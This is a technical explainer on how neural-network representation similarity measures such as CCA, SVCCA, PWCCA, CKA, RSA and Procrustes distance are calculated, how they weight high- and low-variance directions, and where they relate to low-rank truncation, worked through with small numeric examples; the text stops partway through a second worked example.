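# Representation similarity measures and low-rank approximation of neural network activations

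## What it means to compare two networks' activations

Representation similarity measures score how alike the internal activity of two neural networks is when both process the same inputs. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. Together, a layer's activations form the network's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers use similarity measures to find out whether separately trained networks arrive at the same representation, how a layer changes during training, and how closely an artificial network resembles part of a brain. Common measures, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance, often give conflicting results for the same pair of networks. Much of this conflict arises because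 they weight strong and weak patterns in the activations differently. This connects them to low-rank approximation, which replaces a table of numbers with a simpler one that keeps only its strongest patterns.

Comparing two networks' outputs is easier than comparing their activations, but it does not show whether the activations are similar. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns intermediate layers. They note that two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations.

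### The activation matrix

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and the network processes four photographs.

| Input | A | B | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| dog | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| car | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| truck | 1 | 3 | −4 | −2 |

Each neuron has an average activation of 5. Subtracting this average, which is called centring, gives the two right-hand columns. These form the activation matrix X, with n = 4 rows (inputs) and p = 2 columns (neurons). Centring removes each neuron's constant offset, which is the same for every input and so doesn't help distinguish them. Real activation matrices have the same layout, with hundreds or thousands of rows and columns.

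There are two ways to picture X. Each row represents an input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In this space, the cat and the dog lie near each other, and the two vehicles lie on the opposite side of the origin. Each column represents a neuron as a vector of its responses to all n inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses the column picture. It defines a layer as the subspace spanned by its neurons' vectors, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors.

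Running a second network on the same photographs gives a second matrix, Y. Row 1 corresponds to the cat in both matrices, but column 1 of X and column 1 of Y share only their position.

### Why pairing neurons fails

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons, and their outgoing connections to match, does not change the function the network computes. Comparing neuron 1 in one network with neuron 1 in another is therefore meaningless, and the natural remedy is to look for each neuron's closest match in the other network.

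In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four image classifiers that shared an architecture derived from AlexNet but started from different random weights. The four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues correlated the units of one network with those of another over the ImageNet validation images, counting each channel of a convolutional layer as one unit. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share of units without such a partner was 17% in the first layer, rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, and fell to 75% in the fifth.

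Those figures could mean that the networks learned different things, or that they divide the same content differently among their neurons. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six filters to cover a subspace of human faces and another that uses five. A strict one-to-one pairing matches the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one, even though both networks represent the same faces.

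In the small example, suppose a second network has neurons C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (A − B)/√2. C is positive for animals and negative for vehicles. D is positive for the cat and the car and negative for the dog and the truck, so it tracks size. A and B each have a correlation of 0.95 with C, but their correlations with D are at most 0.32 in absolute value. A pairing test would therefore count D as unique to the second network, even though it can be computed exactly from A and B. The first network encodes size in the difference between two neurons rather than in a single neuron, which researchers call a distributed code.

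To allow for such codes, Li and colleagues predicted each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units sufficed in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the experiment could not show whether the networks really differed or the mapping was badly fitted. Later methods mostly compared whole layers instead of individual neurons.

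### Principal components and low-rank truncation

Comparing whole layers requires a way to describe the directions in a layer without reference to particular neurons. The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies one. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction in the space of neurons, which defines a weighted combination of them, and each uᵢ lists how strongly every input expresses that combination. The vᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the uᵢ. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the size of each pattern, and their number r is the rank of X. When X is centred, the vᵢ are its principal components, and the variance of the activations along vᵢ is proportional to σᵢ², so component i explains a share σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ² of the total variance.

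For the four photographs, the first component weights A and B equally, contrasts animals with vehicles, and has σ₁² = 72. The second takes A minus B, reflects size, and has σ₂² = 8. The total, 80, equals the sum of the squared entries of X, so the first component explains 90% of the variance and the second explains 10%.

Low-rank truncation keeps only the first k terms of the sum. With k = 1, the cat and the dog both become (3, 3), and the car and the truck both become (−3, −3). The truncated matrix Xₖ still separates animals from vehicles but no longer distinguishes the cat from the dog.

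The standard justification for truncation is the Eckart–Young theorem. Among all matrices B of rank k or less, the truncated matrix Xₖ is the one closest to X:

‖X − Xₖ‖² ≤ ‖X − B‖², with ‖X − Xₖ‖² = σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. In the example the error is 8, because each of the eight entries is off by 1. The essay *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* explains that the same Xₖ also minimizes the error measured by the spectral norm, which is the most that X − B can stretch any unit vector. For any B of rank k, there is a unit vector w in the (k + 1)-dimensional space spanned by v₁ to vₖ₊₁ such that Bw = 0. Then (X − B)w = Xw, and X stretches every unit vector in that space by at least σₖ₊₁, so no B can have a smaller error than σₖ₊₁, which is the error of Xₖ.

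In the theorem, Xₖ minimises only the error in reconstructing X, which does not depend on Y or the task. If the network's next layer computes A − B to judge size, the best rank-one reconstruction of X removes the difference that layer needs. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that the patterns a second network shares with X are the large ones.

### The Gram matrix and its origins

Another way to avoid pairing neurons is to first compare inputs with each other inside each network. The Gram matrix XXᵀ is an n by n table whose entry for two inputs is the dot product of their rows in X. In the example, the cat has a dot product of 20 with itself, 16 with the dog, −16 with the car and −20 with the truck. The second network, with neurons C and D, has the same Gram matrix, although its neurons look different. The size of the table doesn't depend on the number of neurons in a layer, so two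 Gram matrices always have the same size, and corresponding entries refer to the same pair of inputs. A Gram matrix also determines all distances between inputs. For instance, the squared distance between the cat and the dog is 20 + 20 − 2 × 16 = 8.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could tell whether two networks represent things alike without first identifying what each network's dimensions mean. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that it is enough to compare the distances between the activations that different inputs produce. They trained small networks with three hidden neurons to sort colour samples into five categories, measured the distance between hidden activations for every pair of samples, and correlated these distances across networks. Networks that received the same input encoding but started from different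 random weights correlated above 0.87. Most correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8, though some of those encodings already correlated strongly before training. With so few neurons and categories, the networks probably could not differ much.

Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the same problem, because a model's units have no obvious counterparts among recorded brain cells or the voxels of a brain scan. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed computing a table of dissimilarities between stimuli for each system and then comparing the tables. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe such a table as recording which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The method, known as RSA, spread widely, and *The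 topology of representational geometry* counts more than 3,300 citations of the 2008 paper. These dissimilarity tables and the neuron matching of Li and colleagues were the main precedents for the measures that machine-learning researchers introduced from 2017 on.

### What a score should leave out of account

C and D carry the same content as A and B, so most researchers would want a similarity score to treat the two layers as identical. Choosing a score means deciding which differences between layers to ignore. A score is invariant to a transformation if transforming the activations that way does not change the score. Three invariances matter most.

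- Rotation replaces X by XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix. This covers reflections and the reordering of neurons as well as rotations proper, and it preserves all distances and angles between inputs. The Gram matrix does not change, because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.
- Uniform scaling replaces X by aX for a positive number a. Angles stay the same and every distance grows or shrinks by the same factor.
- An invertible linear map replaces X by XA, where A is any matrix that one can undo. It can stretch some directions and squeeze others, so in general it preserves neither distances nor angles.

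Researchers disagree about the last of these. If we multiply neuron D by four and leave C unchanged, size explains 64% of the variance. The cat's dot product with the dog falls from 16 to −14, while its dot product with the car rises from −16 to 14, so by this measure the cat now resembles the car more than the dog. But the rescaling loses no information, and dividing the next layer's weights on D by four keeps the network's output the same. Raghu and colleagues argued on these grounds for a score that doesn't change under any invertible linear map, because a following layer with weights W can always compensate for such a map A by using A⁻¹W instead.

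In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued against using similarity scores that are invariant to every invertible linear map. They proved that such a score gives the same value to all layers of the same width if each layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and its activations fill every available dimension, because an invertible map can turn any such layer's activations into any other's. They also objected that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along directions of large variance (they cite a proof for linear models), so stretching a direction changes what the network learns next even if its current output stays the same. Finally, they observed that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components, and took this as a sign that scale is meaningful.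 Their plot of this includes only the first two components of one layer, so it doesn't show whether the smaller ones are also similar.

Even rotating a representation can destroy its meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes stand for scales such as bright to dark, which the axes would no longer do after a rotation. Whether two representations count as the same therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison.

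### Linear probes

A researcher can also study what one layer contains on its own by using a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict some property from the layer's activations while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, defined it as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's activation vector for one input, W and b are the probe's weights, and the softmax function turns the result into a probability for each class. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The error fell because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth. Later layers cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones, since each computes its output from the one before.

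A probe's weights are learned, so it can amplify a direction of small variance. In the example, a probe that computes A − B outputs 2 for the small objects and −2 for the large ones, so it classifies size without error from 10% of the variance. After truncation to one component, the same probe outputs 0 for all four photographs.

Suppose two networks represent animals and vehicles similarly but size differently, and size accounts for little of the variance in their activations. A score that weights directions by variance will be high, while one that counts every direction equally will be much lower, even though both are calculated correctly. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score invariant to invertible linear maps cannot distinguish networks that match only in their large components from networks that match only in their small ones. Researchers therefore have to decide which directions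 should count and how heavily, and then what a high or low score shows about what the two networks have learned.

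## How the main similarity measures are calculated

Each measure's formula determines how heavily a direction in the activations counts, and a small example brings out the differences. Let u₁ and u₂ be two uncorrelated signals, each with one value per input, a mean of zero and a length of one. Two layers carry both signals at different strengths:

X = [3u₁, u₂] and Y = [3u₁, 3u₂]

Up to an overall factor, X is the layer with neurons C and D from the photograph example. The signal u₁ separates animals from vehicles, and the signal u₂ separates small objects from large ones. Y is the same layer with neuron D's activations multiplied by three. In X, u₁ explains 90% of the variance, while in Y each signal explains half.

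Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most measures into two families. The first, which includes linear regression, CCA and Procrustes-type distances, fits a mapping between the neurons of two layers. The second, which includes RSA and CKA, starts from a table of similarities between inputs. The two families are closely related, since most of the scores depend on the same cross-product, YᵀX, and differ in how they rescale it.

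In the formulas, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries (the Frobenius norm), and ‖M‖∗ is the sum of its singular values (the nuclear norm). X has p₁ neurons and Y has p₂, with p₁ ≤ p₂. All activations are centred.

### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA finds a weighted sum of X's neurons, Xa, and a weighted sum of Y's neurons, Yb, that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. Each later pair is chosen the same way, except that each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer. The procedure ends after p₁ pairs because the narrower layer has only p₁ neurons and allows no further uncorrelated sums.

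In practice this takes no step-by-step search. The first step is to whiten each layer, which means rescaling it so that all its directions have the same variance:

X̃ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Ỹ = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2)

In terms of the SVD, whitening replaces every singular value by 1. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of ỸᵀX̃. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, derive this with a change of variables. Writing a = (XᵀX)^(−1/2)c and b = (YᵀY)^(−1/2)d gives

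corr(Xa, Yb) = cᵀX̃ᵀỸd / (‖c‖ ‖d‖)

The maximum of this fraction is the largest singular value of X̃ᵀỸ, and the remaining singular values are the later correlations, in order.

Whitening turns both X and Y in the example into [u₁, u₂]. The product ỸᵀX̃ is the identity matrix, so both canonical correlations equal 1.

To get a single score, researchers average the correlations in one of two ways:

- The mean, ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)/p₁ = ‖ỸᵀX̃‖∗/p₁, is the version that Raghu and colleagues used.
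- The mean square, R²(CCA) = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …)/p₁ = ‖ỸᵀX̃‖²/p₁, gives weak correlations less influence. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the first sum but only 0.09 to the second.

After whitening, a direction with a thousandth of the largest one's amplitude counts just as much, even if it consists of noise. Kornblith and colleagues point out that small perturbations can change CCA's results considerably when a layer's singular values differ widely in size. Both common modifications of CCA address this problem.

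### SVCCA and PWCCA

SVCCA truncates each layer before applying CCA. Raghu and colleagues kept enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance in each layer, because they considered many of the low-variance directions to be mostly noise. They then summed the canonical correlations between the two truncated layers and divided by the smaller number of retained directions. In the example, both layers keep both signals and the score is 1.

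The cutoff makes SVCCA depend on scale, because each component is either kept in full or removed. If neuron D in X had a tenth of its amplitude, u₂ would explain only 0.1% of the variance and truncation would remove it, leaving only u₁ for the comparison. Truncation can therefore discard a signal that both networks share. The cutoff also varies between papers. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, keep the top ten components of each layer and call the result simply CCA.

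PWCCA keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical direction in X, scaled to unit length, and let xⱼ be the activations of X's neuron j. Then

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …)/(α₁ + α₂ + …), with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

The angle brackets denote a dot product, so αᵢ measures how much of the layer's activity direction i accounts for.

Morcos and colleagues based the change on how layers develop during training. They compared layers of image classifiers and language models at many points in training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing well after performance had levelled off. They also compared each layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and tracked the 100 most correlated and 100 least correlated directions. The most correlated directions stayed stable, while the least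 correlated soon lost their correlation with other stages of training. The researchers concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise that the network did not need, and that a plain mean over all directions therefore underestimates similarity.

In a synthetic test, Morcos and colleagues gave two layers some shared dimensions and some unshared ones. As the ratio of shared to unshared dimensions fell, the plain mean dropped sharply, SVCCA dropped less, and PWCCA stayed fairly steady. The weights in PWCCA measure a direction's size, whereas the training experiment measured its stability. They present the link between size and importance as a hypothesis.

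PWCCA takes its weights from one layer only, so exchanging X and Y can change the score. The score also changes when X rotates, because αᵢ is a sum of absolute values. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of the absolute entries from 1 to 1.41 but leaves the sum of their squares at 1.

### Linear regression

If we square both the dot products in αᵢ and the correlations ρᵢ, PWCCA becomes the score for an ordinary linear regression, as Kornblith and colleagues prove. Regression predicts each neuron in X from a weighted sum of the neurons in Y, and the score is the share of X's variance that the predictions explain:

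R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖²/‖X‖² = ‖ỸᵀX‖²/‖X‖²

The minimum runs over all weight matrices B. The second form follows because the best prediction of X is ỸỸᵀX, the projection of X onto the space spanned by Y's neurons.

This formula whitens Y but not X. Stretching a direction in Y therefore doesn't change the score, because the regression weights adjust, but stretching a direction in X increases its share of the variance to explain. The score also depends on which layer predicts which. A layer whose only neuron outputs u₁ predicts 90% of the variance in X, but X predicts that neuron perfectly. For X and Y, R² is 1 whichever layer is the predictor.

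### Centered kernel alignment

CKA starts from the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list the dot products between inputs in each layer. If two layers represent the inputs similarly, large entries in one matrix should coincide with large entries in the other. Multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the products gives

Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The left side compares relations between inputs. The right side adds up the squared dot products between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y, so both ways of comparing layers lead to the same number.

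Dividing this number by (n − 1)² gives the linear form of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. The general form replaces dot products with any kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs' activations are. If K and L are the resulting tables for the two layers,

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

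The matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n centres a table by subtracting its row or column means. This estimate is biased when there are few inputs, but an unbiased version exists.

HSIC has no fixed upper limit, and doubling all of X's activations multiplies linear HSIC by four. CKA removes this dependence on overall scale:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

For linear kernels this becomes ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), which is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices when each is written as one long vector. Statisticians have used the same quantity, called the RV coefficient, since the 1970s. In the example, YᵀX has diagonal entries 9 and 3, so the numerator is 81 + 9 = 90. The denominator is √(81 + 1) × √(81 + 81) ≈ 115.3, so CKA is 0.78.

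Kornblith and colleagues also used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives two inputs at distance d the similarity exp(−d²/2σ²). When σ is small, this similarity is close to zero for all but the nearest neighbours, so the score depends more on small distances. They set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant doesn't change the score. In most of their experiments, the linear and RBF versions gave similar results.

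### Representational similarity analysis

RSA traditionally compares tables of distances between inputs rather than dot products. The researcher lists the entries below the diagonal of each network's table and correlates the two lists. The original version used one minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activations as the distance, and compared the lists with Spearman's rank correlation. Other distances and correlations are also common, and the choice affects which transformations leave the score unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues note that the original version is not invariant to rotation, because the Pearson correlation subtracts each input's average activation across neurons, and rotating the layer changes that average. RSA with Euclidean distances is invariant to rotation.

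When the distances are squared Euclidean, the cosine between two centred distance tables is the linear CKA. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the Gram matrix. Centring subtracts the row mean and the column mean from every entry of the distance table and adds back the overall mean, which cancels the first two terms and leaves only −2Kᵢⱼ. In the photograph example, the squared distance between the cat and the dog is 8, and every row and column of the table has a mean of 40. Centring gives 8 − 40 − 40 + 40 = −32, and dividing by −2 gives 16, the dot product between the cat and the dog.

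Williams (2024) showed in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent after such a centring step. Williams (2025) states in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that the equivalence also covers nonlinear variants. Typical implementations still give different numbers for the same data because RSA usually omits the centring.

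### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance is what remains between two layers after the best rotation of one onto the other. Multiplying out the squared difference gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ)

where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best rotation is the one that makes tr(XᵀYQ) as large as possible. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give a short proof of the classical solution. Write the SVD of XᵀY as MDNᵀ, with singular values d₁, d₂ and so on along the diagonal of D. Then tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(D · NᵀQM). The matrix NᵀQM is itself a rotation, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is at most d₁ + d₂ + …. Choosing Q = NMᵀ makes NᵀQM the identity matrix and reaches this maximum. Hence

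squared Procrustes distance = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

In the example, the squared distance is 10 + 18 − 2 × 12 = 4. The best rotation leaves Y unchanged, since the u₁ neurons already match, and the u₂ neurons differ by 2.

Like HSIC, this value depends on the overall size of the activations. Dividing the nuclear norm by the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms gives a similarity between 0 and 1, ‖XᵀY‖∗/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖), which equals 12/(√10 × √18) ≈ 0.89 for X and Y. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) instead divides each layer by its Frobenius norm and reports the squared distance, which is two minus twice the similarity, or 0.21 here. If the layers have different widths, adding columns of zeros to the narrower one makes the rotation possible.

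CKA and Procrustes similarity both use the matrix YᵀX, but CKA adds up its squared singular values and Procrustes adds up the singular values themselves. Williams and colleagues show that the mean canonical correlation from CCA equals the normalised Procrustes similarity between the two whitened layers. They also describe a family of scores with a setting that runs from full whitening (CCA) to none (Procrustes). At the halfway setting, the similarity of X and Y is 0.95.

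Williams and colleagues chose this framework because they wanted distances that obey the triangle inequality, so that two layers close to a third cannot be far from each other. Subtracting a similarity score from 1 does not guarantee this. Suppose three single-neuron layers output u₁, (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and u₂. The middle layer has a mean CCA of 0.71 with each of the others, so its dissimilarity to each is 0.29, but the two outer layers have a dissimilarity of 1, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29. Converting the scores to angles solves the problem, since 45° + 45° = 90°. Clustering and nearest-neighbour methods rely on the triangle inequality, so the conversion matters most to researchers who compare many networks at once.

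### Formulas and invariances

The entries for CCA, regression, HSIC and CKA follow Kornblith and colleagues, and those for RSA and Procrustes follow Klabunde and colleagues.

| Measure | Formula | Same score after any invertible linear map? | After rotation? | After uniform scaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | ‖ỸᵀX̃‖∗/p₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CCA, mean square | ‖ỸᵀX̃‖²/p₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
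| SVCCA | Mean CCA of the truncated layers | Only if truncation keeps the same subspace | Yes | Yes |
| PWCCA | Σαᵢρᵢ/Σαᵢ | No | No | Yes |
| Regression of X on Y | ‖ỸᵀX‖²/‖X‖² | For Y only | Yes | Yes |
| Linear HSIC | ‖YᵀX‖²/(n − 1)² | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | No | Yes | Yes |
| RBF CKA | tr(KHLH)/√(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)) | No | Yes | If σ follows the median distance |
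| RSA | Correlation between two distance tables | No | With Euclidean distances | Yes |
| Procrustes distance, squared | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗ | No | Yes | No |
| Procrustes similarity | ‖XᵀY‖∗/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖) | No | Yes | Yes |

### How variance enters the scores

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CCA and CKA in a common form that shows where they differ. Let uᵢ and σᵢ be the left singular vectors and singular values of X, and let λᵢ = σᵢ², which is proportional to the variance of component i. Let wⱼ and μⱼ be the counterparts of uᵢ and λᵢ for Y. The squared dot product ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² measures the overlap between component i of X and component j of Y. It is 1 if the two components respond to the inputs in the same way, apart from sign and scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

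Whitening removes the singular values, so up to a rotation X̃ is the matrix U with columns uᵢ, and Ỹ is the matrix W with columns wⱼ. Rotations don't affect the Frobenius norm. The mean-square version of CCA is therefore

R²(CCA) = ‖WᵀU‖²/p₁ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩²/p₁

CKA uses the layers without whitening, so the singular values stay in. After dropping the rotations on either side, the entry of YᵀX for components j and i is √μⱼ √λᵢ ⟨wⱼ, uᵢ⟩. Squaring and adding up the entries gives

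CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of both components. Regression multiplies each overlap only by λᵢ, the variance of the X component, because it whitens Y but not X.

Because CKA multiplies variances, large components influence it more than their share of the variance. If we compare X with itself, u₁ explains 90% of the variance but contributes 81 of the 82 in CKA's numerator, or 99%. Its contribution is 90% in the Procrustes similarity and 50% in CCA.

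Comparing X with two other layers, S and T, shows how this affects the scores. Let u₃ be a third signal, uncorrelated with u₁ and u₂. S shares only the large signal with X, and T shares only the small one.

| Layer compared with X | Mean CCA | PWCCA, weights from X | Regression R² for X | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = [3u₁, 3u₂] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| S = [3u₁, u₃] | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
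| T = [3u₃, u₂] | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

CCA gives S and T the same score, even though S matches X in 90% of its variance and T in only 10%. CKA gives them clearly different scores, but it ranks S above Y, even though S contains no information about size and Y contains everything that X does. CKA can therefore be high when one network completely lacks a signal that the other carries, and lower when both contain the same information.

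A method called canonical ridge regression connects these measures continuously. It adds a penalty to CCA that discourages large weights, and thereby multiplies each overlap by

λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) · μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ′)

where κ and κ′ set the strength of the penalty for X and Y. With both at zero, the factors equal 1 and the score is CCA. As κ grows without limit and κ′ stays at zero, a suitably normalised version becomes the regression score. If both grow together, it becomes CKA. At κ = κ′ = 1, X and Y score 0.96 under the normalisation that leads to CKA. Kornblith and colleagues advised against the method for exploratory work, since someone has to choose the penalties and the choice makes the meaning of "similar" harder to pin down. The same is true, less visibly, of choosing between CCA and CKA, which amounts to choosing a penalty of zero or infinity.

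### The dispute over invariance

Raghu et al. and Kornblith et al. disagree about whether the variances should affect the score. For Raghu et al., a stretch doesn't count if the next layer's weights can undo it, so X and Y in the example are the same representation, and CKA's 0.78 reflects a difference that has no effect on what the network computes.

Copying neurons can also lower CKA. If X had nine neurons that all output u₂, its Gram matrix would equal Y's, and its CKA with the original X would fall from 1 to 0.78, although the copies add no information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that two networks can match exactly under a condition called weak alignment and still have a linear CKA below 1, because scaling and duplication change the weights on the directions the networks share. A standardised version of CKA that removes these effects equals 1 for such networks.

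Kornblith and colleagues' objection that training depends on scale applies to the example. A linear model learns along each direction at a speed proportional to the variance in that direction. A new linear layer trained on X would therefore learn to use the contrast between animals and vehicles nine times as fast as it learned to use size, while one trained on Y would learn both at the same rate. If training stops early, the two layers end up with different solutions. By contrast, rotating the activations leaves the distribution of possible training paths unchanged when the initial weights favour no particular direction, as with independent Gaussian weights.

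They also found that scale can carry structure that CCA cannot detect. They trained ten translation models from different random starts, using the Transformer, the architecture of most current language models. Each model's encoder alternates between two kinds of sublayer, and each sublayer includes a step that rescales its neurons individually. After this step, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern in which sublayers resembled others of their own kind, and the pattern was consistent across models. CCA's scores were the same before and after the step because CCA ignores such rescaling. This shows that networks reproduce differences of scale, but not that the differences affect how well the networks translate.

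Any similarity score that is invariant to both rotation and the scale of individual neurons is also invariant to every invertible linear map. By the SVD, every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation, and none of these steps changes the score.

Kornblith and colleagues' other objection is a theorem about wide layers. Suppose X and Y are n × p matrices of rank n, which requires p ≥ n, and a score s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A and every comparison layer Z. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

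To prove this, we construct an invertible matrix A that maps X to Y. The n rows of X are linearly independent, so we can add p − n rows, perpendicular to them and to each other, to obtain an invertible p × p matrix X′. Doing the same with Y gives an invertible matrix Y′. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is invertible because both factors are. Then X′A = Y′, and taking the first n rows gives XA = Y. It follows that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

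Centring lowers the threshold slightly because the rows of a centred matrix add up to zero, which limits its rank to n − 1. The same argument then applies to the first n − 1 rows. With four photographs, for example, the centred activations span at most three dimensions. Any two layers whose activations span all three have a mean CCA of 1, even if one network has been trained and the other has random weights.

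How often this matters depends on how researchers build the activation matrix. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image, and Raghu and colleagues describe two ways of arranging its output. To compare the same layer in two networks, researchers can treat each position as a separate row, which gives many rows and one column per filter. To compare different layers, whose positions do not correspond, they treat each combination of filter and position as a neuron. A layer with 64 filters and 32 × 32 positions then has 65,536 columns, while the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has only 10,000 images, so the theorem applies. It does not apply to a layer of 512 neurons with the same test set. The theorem therefore rules out CCA for very wide layers, but it does not show whether a similarity measure should take scale into account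 in narrower ones.

Raghu and colleagues are largely arguing about what a trained network computes, for which the stretch between X and Y is irrelevant, while Kornblith and colleagues are arguing about how networks learn, where the stretch matters. But neither the facts about gradient descent nor the theorem shows that variance is the right weight for judging what two networks have in common. It would be the right weight only if the directions of large variance are the ones that networks share, which is an empirical question.

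## Why the directions of greatest variance may not be the shared ones

SVCCA removes a layer's small principal components before comparing it with another layer, while CKA keeps them but gives them very little weight. Both approaches work well if the large components contain what the two networks have in common. The SVD does not guarantee this, because low-rank truncation minimises only the error in reconstructing the first network's activations, X. Truncation does not use the second network's activations, Y, or any task's labels, so it may remove directions that match Y or that predict the right answer in a task.

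Statisticians know this problem from other fields, where researchers often reduce each data set to its principal components (principal component analysis, or PCA) before applying CCA. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) points out that the components that account for most of the variance within one data set are not necessarily those that account for most of the correlation between two data sets. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, notes that the assumptions behind PCA carry over into the CCA solution.

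By the Eckart–Young theorem, a low-rank approximation of X with a 99% threshold has a squared reconstruction error of at most 1% of the total. This bound doesn't extend to similarity scores or linear probes, because the discarded 1% can contain an entire signal.

### Two worked examples

Let a, b, s and t be four uncorrelated signals, each with one value per input, a mean of zero and a length of one. For photographs, a might be brightness, b contrast, s the size of the object and t its orientation. Suppose two networks share only a small signal:

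X = [10a, s] and Y = [10b, s]

The columns of each matrix are perpendicular, so each neuron is a principal component. In X, a has 100 times the variance of s, so it explains 100/101 = 99.01% of the total. A 99% threshold therefore keeps only a in X and only b in Y. These two signals are uncorrelated, so SVCCA is 0, even though both networks represent s in exactly the same way.

CKA gives nearly the same result without removing anything. The only non-zero entry of YᵀX is the dot product of s with itself, which is 1. Both ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ equal √(100² + 1²) = √10,001, so CKA is 1/10,001 ≈ 0.0001. The canonical correlations are 1 for s and 0 for the remaining pair, so the mean CCA is 0.5.

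Now suppose the networks share only the large signal:

X = [10a, s] and Y = [10a, t]

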